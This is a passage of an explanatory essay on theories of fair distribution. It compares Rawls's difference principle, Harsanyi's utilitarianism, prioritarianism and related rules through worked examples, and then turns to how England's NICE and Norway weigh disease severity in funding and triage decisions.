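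In Chung's solution, the poorer group's income is the same at every tax rate, because its members respond to a larger transfer by working less. Many rates therefore satisfy the difference principle equally well, and Chung assigns Rawls the highest of them because it gives the poorer group more leisure. This rate is exactly twice the utilitarian one. If *b* is more than 3, both groups have higher well-being under the utilitarian rate. Chung considers this condition realistic. In the United States, the richest fifth of the population had 9.4 times the average income of the poorest fifth from 2010 to 2017, and no country in the same data had a ratio below 3. But people's incomes also depend on their hours and their property, so these ratios don't directly measure how much more productive one group is.

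More seriously, if *b* is 5, Chung's formulas make the poorer group work −1.25 hours at the utilitarian tax rate and −0.75 at the Rawlsian one. Shibata and Wiens (2025), in *Utilitarianism does not dominate*, point out that this violates Chung's own assumption that nobody can work less than zero hours. Once they enforce that assumption, Chung's main result no longer holds. They also object that his Rawlsian government chooses an inefficient tax rate when it could choose an efficient one.

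We can check this by solving the model again for *b* = 5. The well-being figures leave out the fixed number of hours everyone starts with.

| | Tax rate | Hours worked by poorer group | Incomes (poorer, richer) | Well-being (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung, utilitarian | 40% | −1.25 | 0.25, 2.25 | 1.75, 0.75 |
| Chung, Rawlsian | 80% | −0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.25, 0.25 |
| Corrected, utilitarian | 28% | 0 | 1.25, 3.27 | 1.12, 0.90 |
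| Corrected, Rawlsian | 50% | 0 | 1.56, 1.56 | 1.25, 0.63 |

In the corrected model, the poorer group does better under the difference principle and the richer group does better under utilitarianism. The choosers in the original position would therefore face the usual conflict, which they could not settle without a view about risk or fairness. The correction also shows that the group with the lower income under utilitarian taxes has the higher well-being, because it lives on transfers and doesn't work. An index that measures only income misses this, and Rawls considered adding leisure to the list of primary goods.

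In an earlier paper, Chung argued that a utilitarian could reach the same results as Rawls by using the utility function from Rawls's *Restatement*, which flattens out above the guaranteed minimum. Holt, in *The Fundamental Interests of Citizens*, objects that Chung mistakes this function for a utilitarian one. The objection seems fair, since Rawls based the function on what citizens need, not on how satisfied they are. A utilitarian who used it would already be agreeing with Rawls about what matters before adding up anyone's utility.

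### Saving for later generations

Arrow and Harsanyi both argue that the difference principle would forbid saving for the future. Suppose that three generations will have 10 each if nobody saves, and 9, 12 and 15 if the first two invest part of their income. Saving raises the total from 30 to 36 but lowers the smallest share from 10 to 9, so the difference principle rules it out. If technological progress will make later generations richer anyway, the principle even requires the present one to use up its machines and buildings without replacing them.

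Arrow allows one exception, for a growing population. If nobody saves, each generation has less capital per person than the one before, and without technological progress it will be poorer. The worst-off people then live in the future, and the difference principle requires enough saving to protect them. The share of income that must be saved is the population growth rate multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output. For example, if a country's capital is worth three years of output and its population grows by 1 percent a year, it needs 1 percent more capital each year, which is 3 percent of its output.

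Rawls had conceded in 1971 that the difference principle would seem to imply no saving if applied across generations, since later generations can do nothing for earlier ones. He looked for a separate savings rule that people would choose without knowing which generation they belonged to. As Arrow describes it, they agree to leave a fixed fraction of their income to the next generation in return for the same fraction of the previous generation's income. Arrow asks why the fraction should be fixed when richer generations could afford to save more. More seriously, the first generation has no predecessor to inherit from, so cautious choosers who might belong to it would set the fraction at zero.

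This is why Rawls gave the choosers ties of affection to their descendants. Arrow guesses that any justification for saving will have to take a similar form, but he points out some awkward consequences. If fathers care more about themselves than about their sons, and more about their sons than about later descendants, the effect is much the same as giving future people's utility less weight. Many economists already do this, and Arrow thinks the practice has no clear foundation. Rawls's assumption also protects the family from the scrutiny he applies to other institutions. And if parental affection is the only reason to save, people without children shouldn't have to pay for schools or public buildings. Harsanyi also objects to the assumption.

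The *Restatement* avoids these difficulties by having people save as they would want earlier generations to have saved. Its rule requires saving until a society can support just institutions, after which people may stop adding to their capital. This is much more sensible than saving nothing, but Rawls reaches it by limiting the difference principle rather than applying it.

Utilitarianism seems to have the opposite fault. The people alive now are a tiny fraction of everyone who will live over the next few thousand years. If each person's utility counts equally, Arrow says, we should apparently save virtually everything, which offends common sense. Economists usually avoid this by discounting future utility, but it is hard to see why someone's happiness should count less because she is born later.

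Harsanyi didn't accept that utilitarianism demands such extreme saving. A utilitarian can reduce the demand without discounting anybody's happiness, because an extra pound is worth less to people who are richer. Suppose £1 invested at 2 percent a year becomes £7.24 after a century. If incomes also grow by 2 percent a year, people will by then be 7.24 times as rich as we are. If a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, their £7.24 is worth as much to them as our £1 is to us, so there is no reason to save more. We also can't be sure that our investments will still be useful in a hundred years, or that anyone will be there to use them.

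The answer changes if investment earns more. At 4 percent, £1 becomes about £50, which is worth seven times as much to our richer descendants as the original pound is to us. A utilitarian would then have to save more, until the return fell or the future became so rich that further saving was pointless. On Rawls's view, a society that already has secure and just institutions could refuse to save more, because it would owe its descendants those institutions but not a higher standard of living than its own.

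## What other rules are there for sharing scarce resources under uncertainty?

On taxes and saving, as in the hospital, the difference principle lets the smallest loss to the worst-off outweigh any gain to other people. In a late chapter on Rawls, Harsanyi wrote that such absolute priority could have extreme consequences, perhaps even a civil war, and that people acting together normally accept finite trade-offs. The book's editors, Fleurbaey and colleagues, call his preference for the middle ground natural and widely shared. But Harsanyi's own rule trades one unit of utility for one unit, whoever gains or loses it, which isn't a middle position. Several other rules use a different exchange rate, and some also take account of the procedure for deciding who gets what.

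### Prioritarianism

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit set out the view in a 1991 lecture, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has since defended it as a method for evaluating government policy. A prioritarian puts each person's utility through a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and adds up the results:

*g*(*u*₁) + *g*(*u*₂) + … + *g*(*u*ₙ)

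If *g* is the square root, raising someone's well-being from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the total, and so does raising someone's from 81 to 100. Five units for the first person therefore count as much as nineteen for the second. This gives the poor more priority than utilitarians do, who favour them only because a pound adds more to their well-being.

With the square root, society X (4 and 100) scores 2 + 10 = 12 and society Y (5 and 6) scores about 4.7, so X is better. A function that flattens out faster can reverse this. For example, Arrow's −*U*^(−*a*) ranks Y higher once *a* is above about 2.3. Arrow used *a* to describe how cautious a chooser is, whereas a prioritarian uses it to describe how much more the worse-off matter, and doesn't need a chooser behind a veil. Some critics of the veil of ignorance complain that it generally leads away from priority for the worse-off. Moehler denies this in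 an abstract reprinted in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016).

The theory doesn't specify which function to use, so two prioritarians can disagree about almost any practical case. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a deeper objection, which concerns a person whose choice affects nobody else. Suppose a patient can have a drug that gives her a utility of 27 for certain, or an operation that gives her 9 or 49 with equal probability. The operation has the higher expected utility, 29, and she wants it. But the average of the square roots is 5 for the operation and about 5.2 for the drug. A doctor who applied the formula to her possible outcomes would refuse her the operation, even though refusing it would benefit no one worse off.

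### Weighted-rank utilitarianism

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives priority to people who rank low in their own society, however well off they are in absolute terms. She starts with individual choice, using the example of a worker who has a dull job with a utility of 4 and could join a start-up instead. The start-up offers a 20 percent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7, so its expected utility is 4.01.

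We can describe the same gamble as a series of steps. The worker is sure of at least 1. He has an 80 percent chance of getting 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2 and a 1 percent chance of another 1. A cautious person may give each step less weight than its probability. If he squares the probabilities, the start-up is worth

1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1) = 3.10

and he stays in his job. Buchak considers this as rational as maximising expected utility. The function that turns probabilities into weights, here squaring, is his *risk function*.

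For a society, shares of the population replace the probabilities. Everyone in X has at least 4, and half the people have 96 more. The rule gives that extra utility a weight of 0.25, so X scores 4 + 0.25 × 96 = 28, while Y scores 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.25. The rule therefore ranks X above Y, and would rank Y higher only if the weight were about 1 percent or less. The weight is 50 percent under utilitarianism and zero under the difference principle.

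Economists call this type of formula a Gini social welfare function, after the Gini index of inequality. In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) score a society of two people as (3*x*₁ + *x*₂)/4, where *x*₁ is the lower utility, so a unit of utility for the worse-off person counts three times as much as one for the other. With three people, the weights are 5, 3 and 1. They also describe a rule by Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil that averages the minimum utility and the sum of utilities, and arguably reconciles Rawls with Harsanyi. If we use average utility instead of the sum, that rule gives the same 28 and 5.25.

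Buchak has to explain why everybody behind the veil would be equally cautious, since reasonable people differ about risk. She asks how we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it's equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would take the risk. She says we should assume that a person we don't know is as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. People who choose a society for everybody should therefore be that cautious, but not absurdly cautious, like someone who never leaves the house.

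Buchak supports the same conclusion by considering complaints. Anyone who would have done better under another arrangement is owed an explanation, and the worse off they are, the better that explanation has to be. Rawls thought the better-off could accept sacrifices more easily than the worse-off. Buchak agrees, but doubts that the better-off could easily accept losing 2,000 units so that worse-off people gain 10.

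Harsanyi's two cases show how much these rules differ from his and from Rawls's. In the version of the antibiotic case used here, A is 60 and would live to 80, while B is 40 and will die now without the drug. In the education case, the lessons would raise the mathematician from 50 to 80, and the disabled person has 10 without training. The table shows how large the benefit must be before each rule favours B or the training.

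| Rule | Extra life B must get from the drug | Level the training must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | More than 20 years | Above 40 |
| Prioritarianism (square root) | More than 16.6 years | Above 25.4 |
| Weighted-rank utilitarianism (squaring) | More than 6.7 years | Above 20 |
| Difference principle | Any at all | Above 10 |

In Harsanyi's versions, B gains six months and the training raises the disabled person only to 11. Both intermediate rules then give the same answer as Harsanyi, but under them B or the disabled person would get the resource for a much smaller benefit than he would require.

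Weighting people's gains by rank creates a problem that prioritarianism avoids. Suppose Ann has 10 and Ben has 20, and we can give Ann 2 more or Ben 5 more. Neither choice affects a third person, Cara. If Cara has 0, Ann's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1, so Ann's gain counts for 6 and Ben's for 5. If Cara has 100, their weights are 5 and 3, so Ann's gain counts for 10 and Ben's for 15. It's hard to see why we should help Ben instead of Ann just because Cara has more.

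Another objection concerns policies with uncertain results. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that go against everybody's preferences and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. The following numbers illustrate the second problem. A coin toss determines the results of each policy for two people:

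| | Heads | Tails | Score of the distribution | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0, 40 | 0, 40 | 10 either way | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 11, 11 | 1, 41 | 11 either way | 8.5 |

However the coin lands, Buchak's formula scores policy 2's distribution higher. But someone behind the veil doesn't know who she is or how the coin will land, so she faces four equally likely results under each policy. If she applies the squaring rule to these, she chooses policy 1. Buchak could avoid this conflict by scoring the distributions first and averaging over the coin afterwards, but then the choice behind the veil would no longer determine what is just.

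Weithman, whose reply to Buchak appeared in January 2025, objects to the assumption that the choosers have an equal chance of being anyone. He doubts that they could know the size of each class. He also argues that a principle chosen because of those sizes couldn't serve its purpose, because class sizes depend partly on things that may be unjust, such as unequal power in the labour market, and a principle that takes them as given can't be used to criticise them. His argument concerns only a society's basic institutions. He says that rules for scarce medical resources will almost certainly need information about the particular society, and he leaves open whether Buchak's method suits them, so a hospital might still use her formula even if he is right.

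Another rule results from changing the choosers' attitude to unknown odds rather than known ones. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that choosers who dislike such ambiguity would favour a form of egalitarianism with a quite different logical structure.

### A guaranteed floor

The mixed view that Rawls discusses in the *Restatement* contains a simpler compromise, which is to guarantee everyone a minimum *f* and then choose the arrangement with the highest average among those that provide it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea a moral basis by arguing that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether they have as much as others. Jeremy Waldron defended a social minimum with Rawls's own argument about the strains of commitment, since people can usually bear an arrangement that meets their needs. The rule is also popular with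 participants in experiments.

The choice between X and Y under this rule depends on where the floor is set. If the floor is 4 or lower, both societies meet it and X is chosen for its higher average. If it is above 4 but no higher than 5, only Y meets it. If it is above 5, neither does, and we need a further instruction. With a floor of 10, for example, X has fewer people below the floor (one, against two in Y) and a smaller combined shortfall (6 against 9), but its largest individual shortfall is greater (6 against 5).

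The same choice arises with the antibiotic. Suppose we count a life of 50 years as enough. A has already passed 50, and B will die at 40 or 40.5. If the doctor must first reduce shortfalls, B gets the drug and Harsanyi's objection applies in full. If she counts only how many people reach the floor, the drug doesn't change the number, and A gets it. In the education case, the disabled person has a claim to the training if the floor is 11, but not if it is 10.

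Small changes in the floor therefore make a big difference, although no one can say exactly how much is enough. Buchak mentions a more general version with several levels, such as lacking basic liberties, having liberties but too little money, and having more than enough. Only people on the lowest occupied level count. But they will still differ from one another, so we need another rule to decide between them. A floor can limit how much the average matters, but it doesn't tell us how to share scarce resources among people who all have too little.

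### Limited aggregation

Under utilitarianism, prioritarianism and Buchak's rule, enough small benefits can outweigh a large one. Suppose a dose could either give one 50-year-old another thirty years or be divided among 2,000 dying patients of the same age, giving each another week. Dividing it would add about 38 years in total, and all three rules favor doing so. Many people find this wrong, because none of the 2,000 would lose anything comparable to what the one patient would lose.

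The philosopher Frances Kamm discusses a case in which we can save either of two people, and saving the second would also let us cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Voorhoeve turned this kind of judgement into a procedure. We find the strongest individual claim, judged by how much a person stands to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. We then ignore any competing claim that is much too weak by comparison, add up the rest, and help the group with the larger total.

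In the choice between X and Y, one person has a claim to 94 units and the other has a claim to 1. Unless being worse off strengthens a claim enormously, the smaller claim doesn't count and X is better. A gets the antibiotic for the same reason. If six months is too little to count against twenty years, a thousand more patients like B wouldn't change this.

Limited aggregation is harder to accept in the education case. If the training would help 40 disabled people by one unit each, a utilitarian would fund it, because their total gain of 40 exceeds the mathematician's 30. Under limited aggregation, each of the 40 claims may be too small to count. The rule that keeps many trivial complaints from outweighing a dying patient's claim can therefore also favor one privileged student over many people who are much worse off.

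It also makes choices depend on which other options are available. Suppose that claims count only if they are at least a tenth as strong as the strongest, and that we can help one of three groups:

- one person with a claim of 100
- ten people with claims of 20 each
- a hundred people with claims of 4 each

The ten beat the one by 200 to 100, and the hundred beat the ten by 400 to 200. But the one beats the hundred, whose claims are too weak to count against hers. These verdicts form a cycle, like the majority votes that led to Arrow's theorem. If all three options are available, the procedure selects the ten. If the one person then dies before we can act, we should switch from the ten to the hundred, although her death makes no difference to anyone in either group. Voorhoeve accepts that an extra option can change the choice between the other two.

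### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Sometimes two people have equal claims to a scarce resource. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* describes one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Total utility is 1 whoever gets it. If we toss a coin, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5, and the expected total is still 1. Harsanyi's rule therefore ranks tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient equally.

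Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake". According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Robert Strotz published much the same example in 1958. Relative utilitarianism, which *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives from axioms about bargaining, also gives the toss no extra value.

This does little to help Rawls's side. One patient always ends up with 1 and the other with 0, so the difference principle also ranks the policies equally if we apply it to final results, as do prioritarianism and Buchak's formula. Mongin and Pivato point out that this conclusion doesn't require expected utility theory. We need only treat the patients alike and accept that two policies are equally good overall if they are equally good however the coin lands.

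Harsanyi replied that someone who judges for society should be as rational as someone who decides for herself, and so should follow expected utility theory. Sen answered that this assumes a disputed view of what rationality requires. Harsanyi's better reply was that the two patients had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", which determined who would be whom. Before that lottery, everyone had the same chance of being the patient who gets the kidney, so a second lottery would add no fairness.

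Diamond's defenders can answer Harsanyi with Grant and colleagues' distinction between accidents of birth and life chances, which allows us to value the two lotteries differently. Harsanyi's reply also excuses too much. A hospital that always treated the patient from the richer family could say that, before birth, anyone might have been that patient. The person it turns away still has a complaint, because she is a particular person now and nobody gave her a chance of treatment.

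A harder objection to the coin toss is that it is unclear why the first result should stand. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one present and two children, and would rather draw lots than give it to either. If her daughter wins, the mother still has one present and two children, so it seems she should want to draw again, and never stop. The natural answer is that her son has already had his chance, but this means that what is right depends on past events as well as on the outcomes still open to her.

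Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, build a preference for lotteries into the formula. The simplest version for two people multiplies their expected utilities. Giving the kidney to either patient scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product is 400 for X and 30 for Y, so X also ranks higher under this rule. But multiplication on its own gives an equal lottery the highest score even if one patient would gain thirty years and the other six months. Adding the sum of the utilities to the product can correct this, but we then have to decide how much weight to give fairness relative to the total.

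### Prospects or final outcomes?

Diamond compares people's chances before the toss, while Harsanyi's defenders can say that the toss changes nothing about who ends up with what. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it first works out each person's expected utility and then asks how fairly these prospects are distributed. An *ex post* judgement first evaluates the distribution that would result in each possible case and then averages over the cases. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Adler and the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico in which the two methods conflict:

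| | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Expected utility (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Policy 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Someone who cares about equal prospects prefers policy 2, while someone who cares about equal results prefers policy 1, because policy 2 is certain to leave one person with nothing. A utilitarian has no preference, because both policies have the same expected total.

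The conflict is sharper when everyone prefers the same policy. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 81, and another gives them 25 and 64, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Both people prefer the first policy because it gives each of them an expected utility of 45 instead of 44.5. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the final utilities must choose the second, because its sum is 13 and the first policy's is 12.

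Harsanyi had advised anyone who found utilitarianism too unequal to give up the premise about respecting individual preferences rather than the axioms of rational choice. Ex post prioritarians do this. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) showed that a slight departure from the premise isn't enough. Those who judge prospects keep the premise but have trouble being consistent over time, like the mother in Machina's example. Gustafsson and Mogensen's 2025 argument is a further challenge to them, since it starts from people's prospects and arrives at average utilitarianism.

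Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post method, and write that policymakers "should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". This method would mean spending more on dangers such as pandemics and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everybody but severely harm a few people.

People's agreement can also be a poor guide if they disagree about the facts. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a policy gives A 20 and B −10 in one case, and the reverse in the other, while doing nothing gives both 0. Each thinks there is a 60 percent chance of the case that favours them, so each expects to gain 8 and wants the policy. But they can't both be right about the odds. If an official has good evidence that the first case is 90 percent likely, A should expect to gain 17 and B to lose 7, so B supports the policy only because of a mistake about the odds.

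Limited aggregation also depends on whether we judge claims ex ante or ex post. Suppose a million people have headaches, and giving them all a pill would cure the headaches but kill one person at random. Each person would get relief in return for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which many of us accept when we take a painkiller. Nobody has a strong claim ex ante against distributing the pills, but ex post, one person dies so that others can be free of headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid.

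### Lotteries between patients

A lottery prevents favouritism, and if patients would benefit equally, it doesn't reduce the total benefit. If they wouldn't, the loss can be large. For example, if A would gain thirty years and B six months, tossing a coin yields an average of 15.25 years, whereas treating A yields 30. A weighted lottery, with chances in proportion to the benefits, gives A a 98.4 percent chance of being treated and yields 29.5 years on average.

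Philosophers disagree more when the groups differ in size. Suppose we can save either one person or five others. John Taurek argued for tossing a coin, because nobody would lose more than their own life. Kamm has discussed a proportional lottery, which would give the five a 5 in 6 chance of being saved.

| Procedure | Chance of saving the one | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 5 |
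| Proportional lottery | 1 in 6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1 in 2 | 3 |

The proportional lottery gives everybody some chance while usually saving the larger group. But one time in six, four more people die than had to. A defender has to tell their families that they died so that the sixth person could have a chance. In the case of A and B, the defender has to say that A lost thirty years because B won a draw with odds of 60 to 1 against him. Such lotteries seem most reasonable where the benefits are close. If A would gain thirty years and B twenty-eight, tossing a coin loses only one year on average, and B can fairly say that the difference is too small to deny him any chance.

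### Identified and statistical patients

Hospitals often have to choose between a patient they know and people who have not yet fallen ill. Suppose a supply of medicine can either save one patient who will otherwise die or protect 100 healthy people, each of whom has a 2 percent risk of dying without it. On average, protecting the 100 saves two lives. The patient is an *identified* life and the two are *statistical* lives, because nobody knows which of the 100 would die without the medicine.

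A utilitarian protects the 100, and so does a prioritarian who looks at final outcomes, since two deaths at the same age are worse than one. For a prioritarian who looks at prospects (the ex ante method), the options are almost tied. If survival has a utility of 100 and death 0, treating the patient raises the square root of his expected utility from 0 to 10. Protecting the others raises each of theirs from 9.90 to 10, a total gain of 10.05. Saving the identified patient counts for almost as much as preventing two statistical deaths because his bad prospects belong to one person, while theirs are spread over a hundred. Combined with limited aggregation, the ex ante method clearly favours treating him, since a 2 percent risk of death is too small to weigh against certain death, however many people face it.

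This may explain why people go to such lengths to rescue a trapped miner and spend so little on mine safety, but it is less clear that it justifies doing so. The two people who would die are as real as the patient, and their deaths would be no easier just because we can't yet tell who they are. If a test revealed their names tomorrow, each would have as strong a claim as the patient, and the ex ante verdict would change even though nobody's fate had changed.

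The verdict also depends on when we measure people's prospects. A month ago, the patient may have been healthy too, and all 101 people would then have chosen the policy that saves two lives instead of one. Harsanyi's lottery of life goes back further, to before anyone was born. Diamond considers the moment just before the toss, when the patients know who they are. Anyone who judges policies by people's prospects has to choose the time, because the formulas don't specify it.

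## How do health services weigh the worst-off against the size of the benefit?

A public health service usually decides which treatments to pay for before it knows which patients will need them. England and Norway have written rules for these decisions. Both countries first try to get the most health from a limited budget, much as Harsanyi would, and then give some extra weight to severely ill people, as a moderate prioritarian would.

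### Cost per QALY

The usual unit of health is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a condition rated 0.5 counts as half a QALY. Members of the public provide the ratings by judging how bad it would be to have problems with mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety.

In England, the NHS must fund any medicine that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends. NICE's committees divide a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. If a drug costs £10,000 more than existing care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for a year, it costs £20,000 per QALY.

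Money for a new drug has to come from other patients' care. Suppose that this care produces one QALY for every £25,000, so that taking £1 million from it loses 40 QALYs. The £1 million gains 50 QALYs if it is spent on a drug that costs £20,000 per QALY, but only 25 if it is spent on one that costs £40,000. A service that funds the first drug and refuses the second is applying utilitarian reasoning to health alone, because it is maximising total health no matter who gets it.

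NICE normally recommends medicines that cost less than £25,000 per QALY. Between £25,000 and £35,000, its committees also consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALY leaves out and whether the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, they require a stronger case as the cost rises. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, when NICE raised it after a government decision. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result.

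These limits maximise health only if they match the cost per QALY of the displaced care, and NICE admits it lacks the information to check this. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, spending £1 million at £25,000 per QALY gains 40 QALYs but displaces care that would have produced about 77 for other patients.

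### England's severity weights

NICE counts all QALYs equally unless a condition is severe. To measure severity, it compares the QALYs that patients can expect with current treatment to those that other people of the same age and sex can expect. The difference is the *absolute shortfall*. Dividing it by the QALYs that the other people can expect gives the *proportional shortfall*. NICE uses whichever gives the higher weight. The last column shows how the weights change the usual price range.

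| Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Weight | Price range per unweighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 QALYs | 1 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 1.2 | £30,000–£42,000 |
| At least 0.95 | At least 18 QALYs | 1.7 | £42,500–£59,500 |

Suppose 70-year-olds with a certain cancer can expect 1 more QALY, while other people their age can expect 10. Their absolute shortfall of 9 is too small to qualify for extra weight, but their proportional shortfall is 0.9, so the weight is 1.2.

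Giving extra weight to severe disease can reduce the total amount of health. If a drug for a very severe disease costs £40,000 per QALY, £1 million buys 25 QALYs, which count as 42.5 after weighting. The drug passes because 42.5 exceeds the 40 QALYs lost elsewhere in the earlier example, although patients as a whole lose 15 QALYs. NICE openly accepts this and says there is a moral reason to value health gains for severely ill patients more.

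The weights help people with long-term disabilities less than the table suggests, because NICE discounts future health at 3.5 percent a year. Someone who loses half a QALY every year for 40 years loses 20 QALYs in total, but discounting reduces that to about 11, so the loss gets no extra weight.

Before 2022, NICE gave extra weight to the end of life instead. If patients had less than two years to live and a drug added at least three months, committees could weight the gain by about 1.7. The 70-year-olds with cancer would have qualified for that weight, but their gains are now weighted by 1.2. Treatment for a disease that ruins children's health without shortening their lives got no extra weight under the old rule and can now get 1.7. In proposing the change, NICE argued that there was evidence that society places more value on treating very severe disease, but none that it does so for treatment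 at the end of life.

NICE set the numbers by taking the extra weight it had been giving to end-of-life drugs and spreading it over severe diseases generally, rather than by deriving them from that evidence. It reported in a September 2024 board paper that the average weight across all decisions had hardly changed. The figure of 1.7 therefore reflects past spending more than any finding about how much severity matters.

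For very rare diseases, NICE instead accepts £100,000 per QALY and applies a further weight that rises from 1 to 3 as the gain per patient rises from 10 to 30 QALYs, so the limit can reach £300,000. This weight favours the patients who benefit most, which is the reverse of what Rawls's principle would require. NICE gives no separate weight for severity, reasoning that it already selects severe conditions for this programme.

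### Norway's severity criterion

Norway has used severity to set priorities since 1987, but for a long time nobody defined it precisely. The Norwegian government's *Severity of illness and priority setting in Norway* (2015) summarises the proposals of a working group that tried to define it. For doctors treating individual patients, the group described severity in words, including the risk of death, loss of function, pain and urgency. For decisions about whole groups, it recommended measuring severity by absolute shortfall.

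The group rejected proportional shortfall because it treats losing one of two remaining healthy years as being as serious as losing 20 of 40. It also considered the *fair innings* argument, which counts the health that patients lost earlier in life so that everyone gets as close as possible to the same number of healthy years. The group decided that health services should treat disease, not compensate people for past ill health, and that a patient's past health, like their social status, should not affect their claim. A follower of Rawls who compares complete lives would disagree.

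The proposal has six severity groups, from a loss of less than 4 healthy years to a loss of more than 20. The maximum price per healthy year rises from 275,000 kroner in the lowest group to 825,000 in the highest. Tranvåg (2022) gives the corresponding weights as 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. The top weight matches the three-to-one rate in the squaring version of Buchak's rule for two people.

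Norwegian decisions seem to follow this pattern. *Appraising Drugs Based on Cost-effectiveness and Severity of Disease* (2022) covers 188 drugs that Norway appraised between 2014 and 2019. Norway funded 138 of them. In a closer analysis of 83 decisions, the best predictor of approval was the cost per QALY at the negotiated price, adjusted for these severity limits.

Severity remains one of Norway's three official criteria, along with benefit and use of resources. Drug companies still have to calculate absolute shortfall under NOMA's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018), which the Norwegian Medical Products Agency updated in July 2026. The government wants the greatest possible health gain while keeping a special obligation to people with the most severe conditions, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse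 for alle*, a parliamentary committee's report on the government's 2025 plans.

### How much weight would Harsanyi's cancer patient need?

Suppose the antibiotic would give patient A 20 years in full health and patient B, who is dying of cancer, six months at a quality of 0.5. A gains 20 QALYs and B gains 0.25. If B alone gets extra weight, England's highest weight (1.7) would raise his claim to 0.425, and Norway's (3) would raise it to 0.75. He would need a weight of 80 to equal A's claim.

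Even that would be far from absolute priority, which no fixed weight can reproduce because the weight B needs rises as his benefit shrinks. If the drug gave him one week instead of six months, he would need a weight of about 2,080.

The real rules are even less favourable to B, because A is also about to die. If NICE had to assess the antibiotic for two groups of patients, one like A and one like B, both would have a proportional shortfall of at least 0.95 and get a weight of 1.7, making the claims 34 and 0.425. In Norway the working group wanted to measure the loss against the patients' own life expectancy. Patients like B would lose only the 0.25 QALYs they had left, which would put them in the lowest group, while patients like A would lose 20 and get a weight of 2.6, so weighting for severity would widen the gap between them. Shortfall measures what someone stands to lose from the disease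 being treated, which may be little if their prospects are already terrible.

### The rule of rescue

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen gave the name *rule of rescue* to the urge to save an identifiable person from imminent death, whatever the cost. Oregon encountered this urge in 1990, when it ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for its public insurance for the poor. The first list put dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated. The ranking made some sense, because one operation costs as much as a great many caps. But hardly anyone would defend it, and Oregon withdrew the list and moved life-saving treatments up.

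The rule of rescue selects people by how urgent and visible their danger is, which can look like priority for the worst-off but is a different criterion. It favours a 90-year-old in intensive care over a 40-year-old whose cancer nobody has found because the screening budget ran out.

In 2008 NICE declined to adopt a rule of rescue, reasoning that other patients would lose their care. Australia's committee on drug subsidies allows a restricted version. It applies only when there is no alternative treatment, the disease is severe, progressive and likely to cause early death, very few patients have it, and the drug brings a worthwhile improvement. The limit on numbers keeps the rule affordable, but it is hard to see why a dying patient's claim should be weaker because more people share the disease.

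### Ventilators in the pandemic

In March 2020 hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, and doctors faced a choice much closer to Harsanyi's example. Most of the guidance aimed to maximise benefit. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended saving the most lives and then the most years of life. They accepted priority for the worst-off, whether the sickest or the youngest, only where it helped to maximise benefit. Italy's society of intensive-care doctors warned that an age limit might become necessary, partly to save more years of life.

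Douglas White and Bernard Lo published a scoring system for allocating ventilators that several American hospitals adopted. Patients got 1 to 4 points depending on how likely they were to die in hospital, plus 2 for a condition that substantially shortened life or 4 if they would probably die within a year anyway. Patients with the lowest scores had priority. Suppose A is 60, B is 40 and has cancer that will probably kill him within a year, and each has 1 point for his present illness. B's cancer would raise his score to 5, so A would get the ventilator. B's age wouldn't help him, because younger patients had priority only in a tie.

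That tie-break is a fair innings rule, and it is the only part of the system that favours people who would otherwise have had the shortest lives. Being sicker lowered a patient's priority, which is the opposite of what a severity weight does.

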